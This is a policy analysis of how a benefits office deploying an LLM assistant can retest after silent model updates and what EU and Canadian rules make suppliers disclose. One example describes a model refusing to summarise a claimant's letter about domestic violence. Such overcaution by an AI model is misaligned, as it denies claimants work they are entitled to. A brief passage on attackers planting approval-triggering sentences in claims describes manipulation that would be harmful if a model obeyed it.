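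The office has to retest broadly when the model changes, because it can't rely on any one sign to show which claims are most likely to go wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that would predict which questions the old version answered correctly and the new one would get wrong. As its title indicates, it found none that worked everywhere.

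### Does a silent update trigger a new assessment?

In the EU, an assessment usually doesn't hold when the model changes. Article 27 requires an update only when the deployer "considers" that something has changed, so a deployer that doesn't know about a new model has no reason to update. A deployer that does know could still decide that "likelihood: low" is correct, since nothing in the entry depends on a particular model. An entry such as "wrong on 4% of entitled claims, tested on version X in March" is plainly out of date once version X is gone, which makes it harder to justify leaving the entry unchanged.

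Canada requires a department to review its AIA when a system's functions or scope change. A silent update probably doesn't count as such a change, because the assistant still recommends approval or refusal for the same claims. The Canadian rule is stronger because it also requires scheduled reviews, whether or not the department knows of a change. But if reviews are yearly and a change can come at any time, the benefits office would process about 50,000 claims on average between a change and the next review. If the department still hadn't heard of the change by then, it would give the same answers as before.

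The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews when a system handles many cases, when its environment changes rapidly, or when it is at Level III or IV. A department could reasonably treat a model with a life of about a year as a rapidly changing environment.

Abraham and Bucknall propose clearer triggers for providers. Providers would have to fully re-evaluate a model after a large shift in its abilities or refusals, update its documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and issue a logged notice after any change to instructions, filters, routing or tools. The last trigger would help the benefits office most, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about whether a change matters.

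### A retest routine for the benefits office

The office already has 1,000 claims with checked answers from its test before launch. It should keep them as a fixed set and run them before every announced change, and once a month to look for unannounced ones. It should also add about 200 fresh claims at each announced change, as *RADE* (2026) recommends for AI systems generally, because a fixed set gradually stops resembling the claims that arrive. It should store both sets outside the provider's tools, because a provider can retire those tools, as OpenAI is doing with its evaluation service.

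*RADE* gives a simple measure of change,

*D* = Pr[*g*(old version, claim) ≠ *g*(new version, claim)],

where *g* is the outcome, here approval or refusal. *D* includes some noise, since a model can disagree with itself. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found self-disagreement of 2.8% and 7.0% in their 2023 models, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The office should therefore run the old version twice first. If those two runs differ on 30 claims and the old and new versions differ on 80, the update has probably changed something. The checked answers then show which of the 80 got better and which got worse. Staff should also read some of the written reasons, because *D* can't detect a worse reason for the same outcome.

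One run per claim is enough to estimate the overall error rate but not to judge any single claim. None of the 457 reliable changes that Xu and Wu found would have been statistically detectable from one run per model. If the old version got a claim right in all ten runs, the new version must get it wrong in at least five of ten before the difference is significant at the 5% level. With 50 runs of each version, six errors are enough. The office often can't avoid the extra runs by making the model more consistent, because Anthropic has removed the setting that controls randomness and Google is phasing it out.

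The new version has to meet the same pass rule as the old one, both overall and for second-language writers. If it fails, the office stays on the old version while it is still available. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block a failing update, but a gate can't keep a retired model running. If the old version has been retired, or the model was changed without notice, the office has to stop using the assistant until the new version passes.

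Between tests, the office can watch the share of claims for which the assistant recommends refusal. In the running example this is about 33%, assuming it recommends refusing everyone who isn't entitled. With 1,900 claims a week, chance alone moves the weekly share by about one percentage point. If wrongful recommendations doubled to 5,600 a year, the share would rise by nearly three points. An alarm set at a three-point rise would miss this more often than not in any one week, but the rise would be clear over four weeks. A seasonal change in who applies could also set off the alarm, so the office should rerun the fixed set before halting anything.

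Appeals are too slow to give early warning of a problem after the model changes. If an appeal takes four months, the office will have decided about 33,000 more claims by the time the first results arrive. A better check is for staff to decide 50 refused claims afresh each month without seeing the earlier outcome. About four of the 50 claimants will have been entitled if caseworkers overturn only one wrongful recommendation in ten, compared with usually one or none if they overturn nine in ten.

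The fallback is for caseworkers to decide claims without the assistant, so the office has to know whether it has enough caseworkers. If the assistant saves ten minutes a claim, a 19-day outage like the one in June 2026 would add about 870 hours of work, enough to occupy nine or ten more full-time caseworkers for that period. A second model from another provider would be cheaper than extra staff, and the office can test it on the same fixed set without paying for new answers.

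### What this costs in a year

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting after announced changes | 2 changes, each with 200 fresh claims at 1 hour and 80 changed results at half an hour | 480 |
| Keeping the fixed set current | 100 claims at 1 hour | 100 |
| Deciding refused claims afresh | 50 a month at 1 hour | 600 |
| Watching refusals, overturned recommendations and appeals | 2 hours a week | 104 |
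| Following up alarms | 4 alarms, 30 changed results each at half an hour | 60 |
| Updating the assessment | 2 updates at 20 hours | 40 |
| Total | | 1,384 |

That is about four-fifths of one person's working year, or 8% of the time the assistant would save at ten minutes a claim. The total depends heavily on how often the model changes. Google released four Flash models between 19 May and 2 September 2026, a pace of about ten a year. If the software company adopted each one, retests and updates alone would take 2,600 hours, so the office has a strong reason to insist on a pinned version.

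A small town with 2,000 claims a year would save only about 330 hours with the same assistant. The town needs nearly as many test claims as a large office to measure an error rate equally well. Even without the monthly recheck, the routine would take more than twice the time the assistant saves. Towns that use the same product under the same rules could share one fixed set and one retest, and each would need to watch only its own refusals and appeals.

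## What do model providers have to hand downstream today?

The benefits office could test less if its suppliers passed on what they already know about the model. The EU's AI Act sets out two steps for passing on some of it. The model provider describes the model to the software company, and the software company gives the benefits office instructions for use, including an accuracy figure for the finished assistant. But the information required in the first step doesn't have to include the model provider's test results, and the second step isn't compulsory yet.

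The model provider's duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, has relied mainly on talks with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The software company's duty to supply instructions starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. An office that buys the assistant before then can ask for the instructions but has no right to them under the Act.

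### What the software company receives

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model provider's documentation to give system providers "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, enable them to comply with the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII. Annex XI is a longer list of what the model provider prepares for the AI Office and national authorities, which see it only on request. The table draws on Article 53, the European Commission's *Annex XII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*.

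| Information about the model | On the software company's minimum list? | Available to authorities on request? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider cleaned and filtered it | Yes | Yes |
| Number of data points, and methods for detecting bias in the data | No | Yes |
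| Main design choices in training, and the reasons for them | No | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used | No | Yes |
| Evaluation results | No | Yes |
| Measures for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail | No | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" |

Models with systemic risk are, roughly, the most capable ones, whose harms could spread widely through the products built on them.

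Most of the items on the software company's list help an engineer connect the model to other software. For instance, Annex XII includes the maximum input length, which determines whether a claim with forty pages of letters will fit. The list doesn't include how often the model misreads those letters or whether anyone has tested it on second-language writing.

The general standard in Article 53 is more demanding than the list. If a model does much worse on clumsy prose, that is a limitation in any ordinary sense, so the software company could argue that the model provider has to disclose it. But the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information, and in practice the model provider is the first to decide what counts as confidential.

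A software company that uses an open model may receive even less. Article 53 exempts a model provider from preparing either set of documents if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The company can run and examine an exempt model itself, but Article 53 gives it no right to further explanation.

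Under these rules, the benefits office receives only public information. Every model provider, including those with open models, must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The summary describes sources only in general terms, so it is unlikely to show whether the repealed benefit rules appeared in the training data more often than the current ones.

Some model providers also publish system cards, which contain test results that Annex XII doesn't require. The results can help a software company choose a model, but Williams and colleagues found that some of them poorly predict how a model behaves in use. A legal right to these results would not make them more predictive.

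### The Code of Practice's form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) puts the two lists into a single Model Documentation Form. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or system providers. A model provider that signs the code must give system providers the items marked for them without waiting for a request.

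The form's recommended answers are short, at 200 words on the model's intended uses and up to 300 on the kinds of system it suits. The model provider can list restricted uses instead of intended ones. A software company might therefore learn that the model suits "decision support" without learning whether the provider has tested it on decisions about benefits.

Some of the form's restrictions hardly matter to the benefits office. The AI Office gets the exact number of parameters, while the software company gets a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Only the authorities get evidence of the model's authenticity. But when the model runs on the provider's servers, that evidence may be just a web address, which wouldn't let outsiders check which model they are using.

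The code's most useful provision for the office requires a signatory to give the software company, within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, any further information the company needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The company could ask which languages the provider tested and how the model scored in each. If the provider gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the current model and answers a question about the replacement on day 14, 46 days remain for adapting the instructions and retesting.

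This deadline doesn't override trade secrets either, and the office has to persuade the software company to make the request. Requests also only help with problems that somebody suspects. The model provider may know that the model often confuses gross and net income, but the company and the office might not think to ask about it.

Signatories must also update the documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the model, and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's release. The old documentation could help an office investigate a past refusal, if the office recorded which version handled the claim.

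The code is voluntary, but a model provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. The 14-day limit is in the code but not in Article 53, so the software company should find out whether its model provider has signed.

National authorities could learn more about the model than the office can. Suppose the office's FRIA says the likelihood of wrongful refusals is unknown. The national authority can ask the AI Office to request the model's evaluation results if it strictly needs them to check whether the assistant complies with the Act. But the authority must keep any trade secrets in those results confidential, so it may be unable to give the office the figures needed to complete the form.

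### What the instructions for use will contain

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires more information about performance than Annex XII does, because it concerns a finished system with a stated purpose.

| What the instructions must cover | Use to the benefits office | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, the metrics used, and known circumstances that may affect it | Estimating the likelihood of errors | Separate rates for wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals |
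| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Comparing second-language writers with others | Any figure, if the company judges that it isn't appropriate |
| Changes the company planned at the first conformity assessment | Scheduling retests | Changes that the model provider makes later |
| Human oversight measures | Training caseworkers | How often caseworkers catch errors |
| Expected lifetime and maintenance, including software updates | Planning replacements | The date when the model provider will retire the model |
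| How to collect and interpret logs, where relevant | Tracing a wrongful refusal | Records on the model provider's servers |

The software company can produce the accuracy figure without the model provider's help by testing the assistant on claims with known answers. This figure has an advantage over one from the provider because it covers the company's own instructions, documents and tools. However, it applies only to the company's test claims, and the office's claims may differ.

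The phrase "when appropriate" can be read in different ways. Benefits offices serve people who write in many ways, so the company would find it hard to justify leaving out all group figures. But it might report figures by age and sex and omit second-language writing, because it has data only for the first two. The office should therefore name the groups it wants figures for before it signs a contract.

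Article 13 also covers known or foreseeable circumstances that may put fundamental rights at risk. If the model provider tells the software company about a weakness that could lead to wrongful refusals, the company has to pass it on. A company that never asked about weaknesses has less to disclose, though it can't ignore risks it could have foreseen.

The list doesn't include the general-purpose model's name. Without the name, the office can't look up published tests, check the model's retirement date or notice that its supplier has switched to another provider. The Act doesn't stop the company from naming the model, and the office could require the name and version as a condition of purchase.

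### The written agreement

The software company can also seek information through the written agreement it must have with its suppliers. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the agreement to cover what the company needs to comply with the Act, but doesn't list what that includes.

A software company could argue that it needs the model's error rates for each language to report how well the assistant performs for different groups. The model provider could answer that the company can measure those rates itself. Punzi and colleagues point out that the provider also has more bargaining power, because it holds the model, the data and most of the expertise.

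Standard terms could help a small software company negotiate these agreements. The AI Office "may" develop voluntary model terms, but according to Punzi and colleagues it has not yet published any. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, which could clarify what suppliers have to share.

It is unclear who has to sign agreements with whom. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model. Suppose a software company builds a high-risk product on Copilot. A literal reading would require it to have agreements with both Microsoft and OpenAI, even if it has no dealings with OpenAI. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the software company deals with Microsoft and Microsoft gets the information from OpenAI.

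The chain is more practical because a company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify. One weakness, which Schnurr acknowledges, is that Article 25 contains little about what suppliers further up the chain owe each other. If Microsoft's contract with OpenAI didn't cover error rates by language, the software company might have no way to get them.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system provider for the high-risk system. A supplier could avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms, unless its marketing or other evidence showed that it knew of and had accepted such a use. Without this exception, a supplier could end its duty with one sentence in its terms of service and still sell to benefits software companies.

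The Centre on Regulation in Europe, which published Schnurr's paper, received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the paper states that the views are Schnurr's own. Narrower duties would suit large suppliers, but some limit on their duties is reasonable. For example, when an AI agent calls an online search service, the search company cannot know that the result will feed into a decision about someone's benefits.

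Open models raise the same difficulty. Article 25 exempts free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models. A software company that downloads a free model would seem to need an agreement with a developer that may not know the company exists. The developer could be exempt from writing the standard documentation under Article 53 and still have to negotiate individual agreements under Article 25. Schnurr's requirement of a direct contract would avoid this, but the text of the Act doesn't include it.

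Even a supplier that clearly falls under the rule wouldn't have to answer every question. Schnurr reads Article 25 as covering only information that the system provider needs to meet a specific duty, and suggests that a supplier whose input has more influence on the system's risks should have to answer more. In the benefits assistant, the language model reads the claim and recommends the outcome, so on this view the software company could ask the model's provider for much more information than it could ask of the firm that hosts its document store.

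Trade secrets limit these agreements too, although the clause in Article 25 that protects them mentions paragraphs 2 and 3, and the written agreement is in paragraph 4. A model provider would probably rely on recital 88 in the Act's preamble, which according to Schnurr protects suppliers' trade secrets when they share information. Schnurr adds that suppliers may regard performance figures as commercially sensitive. These are the figures the benefits office most wants.

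The office can improve its own contract without waiting for the AI Office's terms. A group of public buyers supported by the Commission has published model contract clauses for buying high-risk AI and updated them in March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The clauses are not binding, and the European Commission (2025) describes the high-risk version as a working document that doesn't reflect its official position. The office could still start from them and add the items missing from the instructions for use. However, the contract would bind only the software company, so a promise to disclose the model's error rates by language would help little if the company can't get them.

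### What a bank would have to answer

The hiring study by Punzi and colleagues examines this problem from the software company's side, with a bank as the system provider. Several of its authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank. The hiring system is an abstract design, not a product in use. It extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form a computer can compare, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision. The bank uses the outside model without training it further.

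To find out what evidence the bank would need, the researchers and the bank's staff broke Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and its list of required technical documents into 94 requirements. They then wrote 1 to 22 questions about how to meet each requirement, 488 in total. One question is which languages the system supports and how the bank checked any translation. Another is how the bank makes sure that changes to an outside model don't lead to inconsistent results.

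The study gives worked examples and marks the evidence that an open model would add, but it doesn't count how many questions would be unanswerable with a closed model. Four of the examples follow, slightly simplified.

| Question for the bank | Evidence possible with any model | Extra evidence listed for open models |
|---|---|---|
| What risks to fundamental rights may arise? | Comparing results for different groups of applicants | Benchmark results |
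| Which features of a CV does it assume predict job performance? | Removing parts of a CV and checking whether the score changes | Analysis of how much each feature matters |
| How does the system compute its score, and can the bank see the whole process? | The model provider's documentation, and the measures used to test the scores | The scoring algorithm |
| Could a fault or change in an outside system cause errors? | Version control and monitoring for unusual outputs | Test reports showing what got worse after a model change |

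This division makes closed models look somewhat harder to test than they are. A customer can run benchmarks on a closed model and repeat a test after an update, as Xu and Wu did with three OpenAI models. Open weights also don't provide a scoring algorithm that a person can read. Outside testing can answer much of the first, second and fourth questions, but on the third the bank would have to admit that it can't see the whole process.

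The gap in information about training data may be bigger. The Act's list of technical documents includes descriptions of training data where relevant, but Punzi and colleagues mark this item as not applicable because the bank does no training. The bank could complete its checklist without learning whether the model's training data contained biased hiring decisions. A software company could likewise complete the checklist without learning that its model was trained on outdated benefit rules.

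Punzi and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly guarantees the information system providers need to show compliance. They argue that access to the more detailed Annex XI documents would help, and that the Code of Practice doesn't close the main gaps. They call Annex XII a strict subset of Annex XI, which is nearly right, except that Annex XII adds a few practical details, such as which versions of related software to use.

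The conclusion is convincing as a reading of the law, but the study doesn't show how often model providers refuse to answer. A large bank might get more from a provider than the Act requires, while a small software company might struggle to get even the required minimum. The researchers have not yet tested the questions with users of a real hiring system.

The study covers the system provider's duties and leaves the FRIA to future work, but one of its 488 questions is how the FRIA identifies, measures and mitigates the effects on fundamental rights. In the case of the benefits assistant, the software company would need the office's FRIA to answer that question, while the office would need the company's instructions for use to write the FRIA.

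## What would a deployer need from the provider to make a sound prediction?

The benefits office would need ten things from its suppliers, but EU rules will give it only parts of some of them. Most would help it predict what the assistant will recommend. They would help less with predicting what caseworkers will do, and hardly at all with predicting what happens to a claimant afterwards.

### Which questions need a supplier's answer

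The table combines the six FRIA elements from RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* with sections of the questionnaire from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The last column shows what an EU deployer can expect once the rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

| Question | Who can answer it | What suppliers would have to hand over | What EU rules give the deployer |
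|---|---|---|---|
| How and why will the deployer use the system? (FRIA a; AIA reasons for automation) | Deployer | Intended behaviour and refusal rules | The finished system's purpose |
| For how long and how often? (FRIA b) | Deployer, except for the model's lifetime | Exact version, retirement date, notice of changes | The assistant's expected lifetime, but not the model's name |
| Whom may it affect? (FRIA c; AIA impact) | Both | Results by language and group | Group results "when appropriate" |
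| What harm may it do, and how often? (FRIA d; AIA impact) | Both | Results for each test item, known failures, incidents at other deployers | Overall accuracy and known risks |
| How does the algorithm work? (AIA system and algorithm) | Suppliers | Exact version, intended behaviour | Some information for interpreting outputs |
| How will people oversee it? (FRIA e; AIA procedural fairness) | Deployer | Logs, known failures | Oversight measures, and help with logs "where relevant" |
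| What will the deployer do if harm occurs? (FRIA f) | Both | Incidents, fixes, logs | No promise that a supplier will fix the model |
| How good are the data and the tests? (AIA data and data quality) | Both | Reusable tests and graders, help with running them | No right to either |

The list leaves out the training data. Knowing where the data came from might help explain a fault, but the office couldn't use that to work out an error rate.

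### The exact version and notice of changes

The software company should name the dated version of the model and record it with every recommendation, so that when someone appeals, the office knows which version was used on their claim.

The change notices that Abraham and Bucknall propose should also list what got worse. If a notice lists more mistakes on forms with empty boxes, the office knows where to start retesting.

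The office's retest takes about 240 hours, or just over three weeks for two full-time caseworkers. If the software company first needs two months to adapt its instructions, the model provider has to give nearly three months' notice.

### Test results the office can rework

Suppose the provider reports that its model correctly read the figures on 95% of 2,000 test pages. The results for each page might show that it read 98% of the 1,800 printed pages correctly, but only 68% of the 200 handwritten ones. If 40% of the pages in the office's claims are handwritten, the office should expect the model to read about 86% of its pages correctly. It couldn't have worked that out from the average alone.

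The provider should state the uncertainty too. With only 200 handwritten pages, the true rate could be from about 61% to 74%, so the office's figure could be from 83% to 88%. The deployer also needs to know the test settings, including the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. If the provider gave the model three attempts at each page and counted the best one, a page the model reads correctly half the time would pass 88% of the time.

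Results by language and group help the office decide where to test. Suppose its claimants write in eight languages. Testing 300 claims from entitled people in each language would let it rule out error rates above 1% wherever it found no errors, but at an hour per claim this would take 2,400 hours. If the provider's results suggested problems in two languages, the office could test those two fully in 600 hours and check the others more briefly.

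A list of known failures should give the conditions and the rate for each one. A deployer can make a forecast if it knows that the model mistakes gross pay for net pay on 3% of payslips that print both in one column, but not if it is told only that the model "may make mistakes with financial documents". If 20,000 claims a year include such a payslip, the office can expect about 600 misread incomes. It can also tell caseworkers which figure to check, which should help them catch a larger share of the mistakes.

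A model provider can find failures that are too rare for any office to see. A fault that affects one answer in 50,000 would occur about 26 times in the 1.3 million conversations that OpenAI used to check its own forecasts. But the provider has to recognise the fault, and it usually can't tell when a model has wrongly refused a benefit claim.

### What the model is meant to do

Suppose the model won't summarise a claimant's letter because it describes domestic violence. If the provider intended this, the same thing will happen with similar letters, and the software company should send them straight to a caseworker. If the provider didn't intend it, the company can report a fault and may get a fix. The office can't tell which without knowing the model's refusal rules.

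The rules should also cover ordinary gaps in a claim, such as whether the model asks for a missing payslip, leaves the income blank or guesses. Several model providers publish general rules for their models' behaviour, but the office also needs to know how often the model breaks them. Punzi and colleagues argue that model providers should state clearly whether their model suits a high-risk use, and under what conditions.

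### Tests, incidents and logs

A reusable test consists of a method for choosing cases, software that runs them and a scoring rule. With these, the office can run the test on its own claims. If a language model does the scoring, the supplier should also provide that model's catch rate and false alarm rate, and the office should check both on a sample of its own cases. The supplier needs to share only a few test items, because a few are enough to show the method and items that circulate widely may end up in a later model's training data.

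Reports of incidents elsewhere are particularly useful to small deployers. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, a town with 2,000 claims a year will see it about once in five years, but fifty such towns together will see it about ten times a year. The first town to notice can tell the software company, which can tell the other 49 without naming the town, so that they can look for the fault before it harms one of their claimants.

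Logs should show which documents the assistant opened, what the income register returned, what the assistant recommended and what the caseworker did. They help explain errors and can also show when staff accept recommendations without checking the evidence. For example, a caseworker who accepts a recommended refusal eight seconds after opening it can't have read the letters.

Last, the software company should help the office test the assistant on the office's own cases. The company can load 1,000 past claims into a copy of the product that can't alter live records. The office should keep the correct answers to itself so that the company can't tune the assistant to them.

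### What the full list would change for the office

The software company's 96% accuracy figure alone was compatible with anything from 0 to 3,600 wrongful refusals a year. Suppose the company also gives the office its results for each of 2,000 test claims. The assistant got 80 wrong, and in 56 of those it recommended refusing someone who was entitled. If the test claims resemble the office's own, the office can expect between about 2,100 and 3,600 such recommendations a year.

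The office can also test its caseworkers. In the earlier example, they overturned between 83% and 94% of wrongful recommendations. Without the test, the office has to allow for any rate from 10% to 90%.

| What the office has | Wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|
| The 96% accuracy figure | 0 to 3,600 |
| The accuracy figure and the results for each test claim | 210 to 3,240 |
| The accuracy figure and its own test of caseworkers | 0 to 680 |
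| All of these | About 130 to 610 |

The caseworker test narrows the range far more than the supplier's results do, and no supplier can run it without the office's staff.

The supplier's results are more valuable for finding out who is at risk. In the running example, second-language writers receive 1,600 of the 2,800 wrongful recommendations. If caseworkers overturn nine in ten, 280 people are still wrongly refused, 160 of them second-language writers. The office could have a second caseworker look at every refused claim. At ten minutes a claim, this would take about 5,000 hours a year, or 20 hours for each wrongful refusal it prevents. Rechecking only second-language claims would take about 740 hours, or 5 hours for each one. (This assumes that the second caseworker catches nine in ten of the remaining errors, and that second-language writers make up the same share of people who aren't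 entitled.)

The office still has to forecast the consequences almost entirely on its own. Another town may report what happened to people it wrongly refused, but rents and savings differ from place to place. The office could phone 100 refused claimants after three months and ask whether they had kept their homes. It would learn more from those calls than from anything on the list.

### Who has proposed something similar

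Three existing documents cover parts of this list, but all of them are voluntary unless a buyer writes them into a contract.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives guidance mainly to developers of large models. It recommends that they identify foreseeable uses, misuses and effects on fundamental rights, and report risk factors to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities. It notes that products in particular sectors may need further guidance.

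NIST has drafted templates for public documentation of models and datasets. The draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), divides the information into required, recommended and optional fields. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and planned a revision that might be the last. It will then propose the text as an international standard.

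The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies that buy a finished system. A lighter version covers AI that isn't high-risk, according to the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

| Item | NIST's draft | EU model clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Recommended if outsiders can use the model | Version of the product, and how it uses outside models |
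| Notice of changes | Change log optional | New documents at least after each "substantial modification" |
| Results for each test item | Overall results recommended, uncertainty optional | Test logs and signed test reports |
| Results by language and group | Optional | Accuracy for specific groups |
| Known failures | Recommended in some cases | Foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| Intended behaviour | Intended tasks recommended if defined, training to refuse requests optional | Intended purpose |
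| Reusable tests and graders | Description of test data recommended | Description of test procedures and data |
| Incidents at other deployers | Recommended if the model is already in use | Only through updated risk documents |
| Logs | Not covered | Supplier keeps them, real-time access optional |
| Tests on the deployer's cases | Not covered | On request |

A model provider could follow NIST's draft and still leave out most of what the office needs for a forecast. The draft also covers only the model, not the filters that usually come with it, because NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature. In response to an earlier outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

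NIST's draft lets anyone write a "profile", a version for a particular use that makes optional fields mandatory. Benefits agencies could write one that requires a change log, uncertainty estimates and error rates by language, and refuse to buy products whose models lack this information. This seems easier than designing a new standard.

The EU clauses go further. They require the supplier to provide technical documentation as well as instructions for use, and to test the system in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. An optional clause also requires the supplier to cooperate with the buyer's fundamental rights assessment, and the benefits office has good reason to include it.

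The clauses fit products built on general-purpose models less well. The training data clause assumes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data, but a software company using a closed model doesn't have that access. An unannounced change to the model may also not count as a "substantial modification", so the office should add its own clause requiring notice of changes. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the 2025 update as minor and finds that the official commentary gives buyers little help in applying the clauses.

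### Secrets, attackers and cost

Suppliers can object that such disclosures would reveal trade secrets, even though the list leaves out the model's weights, training data and source code. Results for each test item could show a competitor where a model is weak, and the software company may regard its standing instructions as its main asset. Punzi and colleagues accept that protecting trade secrets can be proportionate, though it leaves system providers with less evidence.

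Suppliers can limit this risk by giving different recipients different amounts of detail. Amironesei and Dunietz list open download, registration and tiered access as ways to distribute documentation, and expect customers and regulators to receive more than the public. One possible division is this:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Public | Version, retirement date, intended behaviour, overall results |
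| Customers, under a confidentiality agreement | Results by item and group, known failures, incidents without names |
| Independent testers | Hidden test items, and weaknesses that attackers could use |

If the office relies on an error rate that it must keep confidential, a claimant who appeals can't use that figure. The office should therefore publish the results of its own tests and make sure its contract allows this. The EU clauses already let a buyer publish the conclusions of an audit.

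A list of failures could also help attackers. Someone who knows that a certain sentence in a letter makes the assistant recommend approval can put that sentence in a false claim. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that test results can help malicious users as well as honest buyers. Barrett and colleagues would allow developers to leave security weaknesses out of public documents, especially if auditors or organisations that share security information can see those weaknesses.

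In benefits decisions, the most important failures are wrongful refusals, and these are mostly safe to disclose. A fraudster gains little from knowing that the assistant is too harsh on second-language writers, because few people want to be refused. The office could publish the causes of wrongful refusals and keep the causes of wrongful approvals confidential. A few faults would cause both, such as a misread date that helps one claimant and harms another.

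The work of providing information is a more serious problem for some items than for others. A supplier can prepare test results once and send them to every customer. If this takes the software company 500 hours and saves each of fifty towns 50 hours, the towns save 2,500 hours in total. Many stakeholders, especially in industry, told NIST that standard documentation would reduce work for both its writers and its readers.

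Testing on a deployer's own cases takes the supplier time for each customer. Under the EU clauses, the supplier normally can't charge extra for this, so it will probably raise its price. The buyer pays the auditor for any audit, and also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit finds a breach. A town that saves 330 hours a year with the assistant couldn't justify an annual audit on its own.

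### Local knowledge and skill

Model providers don't know how a benefits office works, so they can't predict how many tenants will lose their homes or whether a caseworker will read the letters. They can still share what they know about their models. A provider can measure how well its model reads handwritten Turkish without knowing any housing benefit rules, and the office can combine that result with its own count of handwritten Turkish letters.

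Another objection is that deployers wouldn't know what to do with the information. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports this, since none of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Most focused on data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks. An office without a statistician might ignore 2,000 test results, or use only the ones that make the product look good.

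However, FRA's finding covers providers too, so moving the whole assessment to them wouldn't solve the problem. Deployers can share a specialist instead, as Dutch schools did when SURF assessed Copilot for all of them. If fifty towns hired one independent tester and built a shared set of 1,000 claims with checked answers, each town would contribute 20 hours, at an hour a claim. A town that added 100 local claims would spend 120 hours in total, compared with 1,000 for a full test of its own.

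The model provider could also give an independent tester confidential failure reports that the towns can't see, and the tester could keep the shared claims away from the software company. The EU clauses allow a buyer to use an independent auditor once a year and after each substantial modification, and neighbouring towns could appoint the same auditor.

If the towns share a tester that overlooks claims involving foreign pensions, all fifty towns will overlook them. Each town should therefore still test the unusual cases its caseworkers know about, and it has to test the caseworkers itself. The tester should work for the towns, because one that the software company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

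### Who should have the duty to predict?

The argument for having the deployer make the forecast is that it decides whether to use the assistant at all. It knows the claimants, employs the caseworkers and can stop the system the same day something goes wrong. If someone else made the forecast, the office could treat the launch as already approved. A public body also owes its claimants a lawful decision, and it can't pass that duty to a vendor.

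The software company that provides the system is better placed to predict what the assistant will recommend, because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and connected the register. It can also test the complete product once for all its customers, and it makes money from selling the assistant for this purpose. However, a forecast of poor results would cost it sales, so someone else should check its figures.

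The argument for making the model provider responsible is that only it can see inside the model and change it. It knows about a new version before anyone else, and one measurement of a fault can apply to thousands of products. But it would have to forecast uses it has never seen. If the law made it liable for all of them, it might forbid high-risk uses in its terms of use. Benefits offices would then lose good products, or caseworkers would use general chatbots unofficially.

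An independent body would have no stake in selling or launching the model. It could employ specialists that small deployers can't afford, and receive information that suppliers won't give to customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that protecting rights requires public technical capacity, because reliance on a supplier's closed product can limit what users and regulators can inspect. Speed would be a difficulty. If a model is available for a year and the body takes three months to test it, a deployer must either wait for a quarter of that year or launch without the result. The body also wouldn't know how carefully each deployer's caseworkers work.

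Barrett and colleagues propose that an organisation should take responsibility for a risk task if it has enough information or capability to act usefully, could develop that capability, or has substantially more of either than others in the chain. For the benefits assistant, the model provider would be responsible for reporting changes and known failures, the software company for the product's error rates, and the office for forecasts about staff and consequences. An independent tester would check the error rates.

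Dividing the duty this way is better than giving all of it to one party, but it can leave gaps. Some faults exist only where two suppliers' components meet, and each supplier may assume that the other is checking for them. The software company should be responsible for these faults too, because it joins the components. The office should still be responsible for the complete forecast, and should not launch if a supplier's part of it is missing.

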